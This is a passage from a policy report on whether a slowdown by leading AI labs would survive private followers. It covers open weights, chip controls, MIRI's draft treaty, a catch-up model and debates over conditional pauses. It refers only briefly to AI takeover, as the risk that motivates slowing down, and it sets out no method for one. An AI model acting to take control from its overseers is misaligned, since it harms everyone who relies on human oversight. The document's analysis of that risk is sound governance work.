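Regulators would also have to notice a follower before it passed the leaders, which would be hard if the company released nothing. A law could require every developer above some compute threshold to report its training runs but impose the slowdown only on those near the frontier. Reporting is a small burden for a follower and doesn't slow its development.

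More companies would also be at the frontier by the time the slowdown ended. That would be good for competition but would make the unilateralist's curse worse, especially if some of the newcomers were careless. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in August that policies avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies, and exempting a careless follower would disadvantage them. Amodei would exempt followers from the speed limit, but he partly addresses this concern by asking for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, including theirs. That combination seems better than either a freeze for everyone or a complete exemption for followers.

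### The dispute over open weights

Among the followers, governments have the least control over open-weight developers once a model is released. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, the Trump administration considered action against Chinese open models, including sanctions on companies it accused of distilling American models. Some officials considered banning American businesses from using the Chinese models. In response, technology companies signed a letter defending open weights. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but later did, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

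Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign the letter, and Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei responded in an Anthropic statement. He accepted the letter's claims that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted tests to settle those two questions.

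He also thought a ban would miss the people he worried about. A criminal or a hostile army would ignore an American rule about which models businesses may use, while law-abiding companies would lose a cheap product and Anthropic would lose some competitors. His argument also applies to slowing AI, because Moonshot doesn't need American users to train its next model, although losing them might make it less attractive to investors.

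Amodei proposed three alternatives.

The first was mandatory testing before release, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. This could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but a Chinese company could still publish such weights, and Americans could download them from a server abroad. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government's agreement.

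The second was a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. It would hurt followers that depend on the leaders' outputs, wherever those followers are based, but would have little effect on those that can advance on their own.

The third was to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, which affects training itself.

The recent American rules on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad also affect Moonshot's ability to build its next model more directly than a ban on using its last one would have.

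### Chips and cloud services

Governments can control chips without identifying every developer, because a few companies make the best chips. In his second essay, Amodei backed three bills on chip controls, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. IFP also wants the Commerce Department to track who buys American chips.

Enforcement is patchy. In early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, according to Hashim and colleagues.

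Export controls also don't cover laggards at home. To cover them, a government would need to license large domestic chip purchases or require buyers to report them. Either rule would make a project on the scale of Grok 4 easy to find, but one on the scale of Kimi K3's pretraining would escape notice unless the reporting threshold were fairly low.

Developers can get around limits on buying chips by renting them. Biden's order therefore told American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to check the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but when Trump revoked the order, it became uncertain whether they would be adopted. The proposal covered only foreign customers, so an American billionaire could have rented the same chips without the cloud company having to report it.

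Chip controls hardly affect volunteers with gaming cards or people fine-tuning a model they have downloaded. They also work slowly, since chips people already own keep running.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Only an agreement among governments could cover all four kinds of laggard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), is the most detailed draft. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in all other countries. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

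On paper, this would cover every laggard that has mattered so far. DeepSeek-R1 would have been illegal, and Covenant AI and Pluralis would have needed approval for their training runs over the internet.

To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴, so a group just under the limit couldn't finish a banned run soon enough to be useful.

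That safety margin disappears if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and calculate that the monitoring threshold would have to fall just as fast. A threshold of 16 chips would drop to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years it would be less than one chip, and governments would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway.

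They therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is the most intrusive part of the draft, but it is hard to leave out because Barnett found that many past innovations needed very little compute.

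A new kind of algorithm could still defeat the agreement. Steven Byrnes thinks the kind of human-level AI he expects might need only ten H100s to train, which would fall under the 16-chip limit from the first day. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not be robust to an approach that needs so little compute.

Private companies in countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips, and their governments would face sanctions. If those failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt a project. Enforcing the agreement against a private laggard would thus involve a difficult dispute between states.

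Scher and colleagues say the political will for any of this doesn't exist yet, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The United States and China have made a small start. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

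## How much time would a unilateral slowdown buy?

A simple model shows which uncertainties about private followers matter most. It is an illustration made for this report with round numbers, not a forecast.

Let *g* be the followers' lag, counted in months of normal frontier progress. Let *r* be the leaders' speed after they slow down and *s* the followers' speed, both as fractions of the frontier's normal pace. A full pause means *r* = 0, and a follower that advances as fast as the frontier normally does has *s* = 1. The gap closes by *s* − *r* each month, so the followers catch up after

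*g* / (*s* − *r*) months

if *s* is greater than *r*. Otherwise they never do.

Now suppose the leaders pause for *D* months. Without the pause, the world's best model would have improved by *D* months of normal progress. With it, the leaders stand still while the followers cover *sD* months of progress, and the first *g* of those only bring them level. The pause therefore delays the world frontier by

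*D* − max(0, *sD* − *g*) months.

A 24-month pause buys four months if the followers start four months behind (*g* = 4) and advance at the frontier's usual pace (*s* = 1), because they catch up after four months and advance the frontier for the other 20. If they start seven months behind (*g* = 7) and advance at half that pace (*s* = 0.5), the pause buys 19 months, because they take 14 months to catch up and then make five months of progress in the remaining ten.

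The table shows how many months of delay the same 24-month pause would cause for other values. A four-month lag is typical of public tests, a seven-month lag allows for unreleased models, and twelve months is about the longest lag the evidence supports.

| Followers' lag (*g*) | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.75 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| 7 months | 7 | 13 | 19 | 24 |
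| 12 months | 12 | 18 | 24 | 24 |

### Why the followers' speed matters most

If the followers catch up before the pause ends, the delay is *g* + (1 − *s*) × *D*, where *g* is the followers' lag, *s* is their speed and *D* is the length of the pause. Each extra month of lag adds one month to the delay, however long the pause is. Lowering *s* by 0.1 adds a tenth of the pause's length, or about two and a half months for a two-year pause and six months for a five-year pause.

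The followers' speed hardly matters for a short pause. A complete six-week pause delays the frontier by the full six weeks if the followers are at least six weeks behind and move no faster than the frontier normally does. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro was nine weeks behind when Moonshot published it.

Nobody has measured *s* directly, but some published estimates imply a value. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. Covering four to eight months of progress in twelve months implies that *s* is between one third and two thirds. This estimate is for China as a whole, so it is only a rough guide to a private company's speed.

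Compute gives another estimate. The leading American labs' 1.9-fold advantage in research speed, from Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, makes *s* about 0.5. A formula in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, taken from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, allows for larger gaps:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

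A follower with as much research labour as the leader but a tenth of the compute would advance at about 0.35 (0.1^0.45) times the leader's speed. If AI systems did nearly all the research, a follower with a tenth of the chips might also have only a tenth of the labour, which would reduce its speed to a tenth of the leader's. These figures describe developers making their own discoveries, so they fit progress beyond the frontier better than catching up to it.

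The measured lags suggest a much higher number. They have shown no clear trend since 2024, so followers have moved about as fast as the leaders, at least while they had leaders to copy. But Anthropic may recently have sped up a great deal. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that historical rate. If followers had stayed at the old rate, they would be falling about two weeks further behind every month, which the public lag doesn't yet show.

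The value could also be above 1. If a pause sent researchers, investors and rented chips to followers four months behind, and they advanced at 1.2 times the frontier's normal pace, then after two years the frontier would be a little under a month ahead of where it would have been without the pause. That seems unlikely, because a follower would have to advance faster than today's leaders do, with far less compute and nobody to copy.

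### Unreleased models and borrowed speed

The lag *g* is larger than public scores indicate, because the leaders have finished models that they have not released. If the true lag is seven months instead of four, every delay in the table's first row grows by three months, up to the limit of 24 months.

Those models can also raise *s* for a while. A lab that stopped training but kept releasing models it had already finished would give followers several months of new outputs to learn from. Suppose followers stay at full speed for the first four months of a two-year pause and then drop to half speed. With a seven-month lag, the delay is 17 months, compared with 19 at half speed throughout. Anyone watching public scores would also see the leaders still improving and might conclude that the pause was fake.

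Followers may also slow down once they reach the frontier and have nothing left to copy. If they closed the seven-month gap at full speed and then advanced at a quarter of that speed, they would catch up in seven months, but the pause would still delay the frontier by almost 20 months. How fast followers can advance beyond the frontier affects the date of the next dangerous model more than how soon they reach it.

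All this treats *s* as independent of *r*, although much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders. Let *h* be the share of their speed that they would keep if the leaders stopped completely. If the rest rises and falls in proportion to the leaders' own speed,

*s* = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *r*.

With *h* = 0.5, for example, followers move at half speed when the leaders pause and at three-quarters speed when the leaders go at half speed. The gap closes by *h* × (1 − *r*) each month. With a seven-month lag, the followers catch up in 14 months if the leaders pause and in 28 if the leaders go at half speed.

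In both cases, the leaders have given up 14 months of progress by the time anyone overtakes them. In general, they give up *g* / *h* months, regardless of their speed. On these assumptions, a lead allows a fixed amount of delay, which the leaders can use up quickly by pausing or slowly by pacing. A seven-month lead allows seven months of delay if the followers are fully independent, and 28 months if they would keep only a quarter of their speed during a full pause.

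The proportional rule is probably too simple. During a pause, followers would still have access to the leaders' old models, published papers and former employees, so their speed would fall gradually. A modest slowdown might not reduce their speed at all, since they would still have models better than their own to learn from.

Theft would change the calculation far more, because *g* would immediately fall to zero if someone stole the weights of the leaders' best model. Parrack therefore regards the American lead as unreliable until the labs are better protected. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead over China at superhuman capability levels. A volunteer network is less likely than a government to steal weights, but it could download them if a thief published them.

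### The delays that AI Futures has modelled

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several real or proposed measures would slow the leading labs' progress toward two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues all expect the first milestone in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development substantially.

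The first three rows below come from Lifland and the last from Larsen and Dean.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Main assumption | Followers mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Other research continues | China |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks to the first milestone, 4 to the second | The lab keeps it up as AI takes over research | China |
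| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months to the first, 3.5 to 5 to the second | Starts in January 2027 and covers every model improvement | China |
| 15% cap on research compute | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Starts in January 2027 | None |

(An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.)

None of these estimates accounts for private followers. They describe how much later the leading labs would reach a given point, which equals the world's delay only if nobody else reaches it first. An appendix to Larsen and Dean's proposal discusses limiting pacing to frontier companies, which would leave followers free to continue.

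Postponing the pretraining run gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues and the run will presumably start with better methods. If the estimate of a two-to-three-day delay is right, the lab will still advance at about 94% of its normal speed during the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

A waiting period can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies to each new model in turn. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is limited because researchers use an older model in the meantime that is only slightly worse.

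In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that a compute cap slows research immediately, whereas the benefits of a waiting period come later, and that the best policy would combine the two. Which policy is more effective may depend on why Anthropic has sped up. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because the company probably increased its research compute too, and concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute.

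The forecasts also depend on assumptions about research that nobody can yet check. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the AI Futures model so that AI gets better only slowly at judging whether a good test result reflects something of real value. The second milestone then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if this judgement improves as fast as AI Futures assumes. Changing this one disputed assumption therefore moves the date by 20 months, more than any of the modelled slowdowns does.

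### Would these delays survive private followers?

In the simple model, the delay from a slowdown of any strength is the smaller of the progress the leaders give up, (1 − *r*) × *D*, and the limit that followers impose, *g* + (1 − *s*) × *D*. If followers move at full speed, that limit is their lag, *g*.

Followers who move no faster than the frontier normally does therefore can't undermine a slowdown that sets the leaders back by less than their lead. The pretraining delay and the 14-day wait are both well within that limit. The longer waiting period is close to the limit, because it delays the second milestone by up to five months. If followers were four months behind and lost no speed, that delay would shrink to four months.

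The compute cap fails the test. ronbodkin gives July 2027 as AI Futures' median date for the second milestone. If the cap turned those six months from January into 18, the leaders would be moving at about a third of their normal speed. Full-speed followers would pass them after six months with a lag of four, or after ten and a half with a lag of seven, and only four to seven months of the intended year would survive. If the followers moved at half speed instead, they would not catch up within the 18 months, and the whole year would survive. (This treats progress as steady, which it wouldn't be in an intelligence explosion, so the figures are very rough.)

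Restricting the followers' chips could therefore preserve more of the delay from a long slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete and finds that halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of task length. The model assumes that new algorithms come from experiments that need compute, which rules out runaway progress driven by software alone. If the model is right, a rule that halved the growth of followers' compute would halve their rate of progress. If followers were four months behind at the start of a two-year pause, the rule would raise the delay from four months to 16.

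If one company slows down while the other leading labs continue at full speed, it can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over them. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead that it could use this way. In that case, even a two-year pause by Anthropic alone would delay the frontier by less than a month.

### Are a few weeks worth having?

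Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is also useful as practice. The case for practice doesn't depend on the number of days. Companies have to learn which research counts as capabilities work, how auditors can check a limit and how staff get around it, and it is safer to learn this before a longer slowdown becomes urgent. Everyone at the AI Futures Project who worked on its August proposals agreed that companies should start piloting moderate pacing immediately, but they disagreed about whether aggressive pacing was already a good idea.

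In the model, if a lead allows seven to 14 months of delay, using two to four weeks for practice also leaves most of that time for later.

Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI from taking control, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 more days. His assumptions are generous to Anthropic, and Gould and Bostock's figure is lower, at 37 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer waits without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

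The delays also look short by Amodei's own standard. In his first essay he hoped for an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide it. In the simple model, a two-year pause by all the leaders would delay the frontier by at least one year if followers started four months behind and moved at no more than about two thirds of normal speed, or started seven months behind and moved at no more than about four fifths. It would give the full two years only if followers moved at less than about a sixth of normal speed with the four-month lag, or about three tenths with the seven-month lag.

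Even that might not be enough. Lifland believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. Larsen and Dean say that the year gained from their compute cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. On this view, a year that ends in an agreement covering the followers is worth far more than a year of extra safety research after which everyone races again.

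Parrack gives a reason the slowdown itself could be smaller than it looks. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release. If a steadier pace prevented such interruptions, the leaders might lose little speed overall. A slowdown that small should reassure anyone worried about losing a lead, but it would also do little to delay dangerous AI.

### Slowing only while a lead remains

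Many people who favour a slowdown would end it if a follower was about to overtake. The AI Futures Project recommends that the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent, so it expects a slowdown by one country to buy at most about a year. Lifland favours a pause, but if it led to no deal and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible.

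*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a similar plan for a single company. The company would stop capabilities research on terms that suit its own teams, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause. Irving points out that a conditional pause is harder in one way than an unconditional one, because managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how rivals were responding, which companies don't often do.

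The blogger Scott Alexander would rather save most of the lead for the end. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If both fail, he falls back on what he calls Plan C, in which the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, then work on its safety until less careful companies were about to beat them. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his worry that stopping now would throw this chance away. Mowshowitz accepts that many of the good outcomes may come from Plan C, but expects reasonable calls for unilateral stopping to help the plan more often than they hurt it.

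Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, applies the argument directly to trailing companies. Safety measures cost money and time, so companies need a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused now, Decker argues, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes a pause now look like a waste of the lead. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says that his views are independent.)

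There is a good case for saving some of the lead for later. The AI Futures Project says time is more valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are greater and stronger AI can help with safety research. But it warns that a slowdown planned for later may never happen, because the government may change its mind or people may not agree in time that the danger has arrived. Vitalik (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C is the same in practice as openly trying to dominate the technology, since under both, the people who consider themselves responsible are supposed to accelerate.

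Any plan to pause until the lead runs out also depends on measuring the lead correctly. If the leaders believe they are seven months ahead and expect followers to move at half speed, they can plan a 14-month pause. But if the true lead is only four months, a follower will pass them after eight months and be three months ahead by month 14. If a new training run takes three months, the leaders would have to decide to restart by the fifth month to avoid falling behind. They might be able to measure Moonshot's progress in time, because it publishes its models within weeks of announcing them. They might have no measurement of progress at Safe Superintelligence or in a billionaire's private project.
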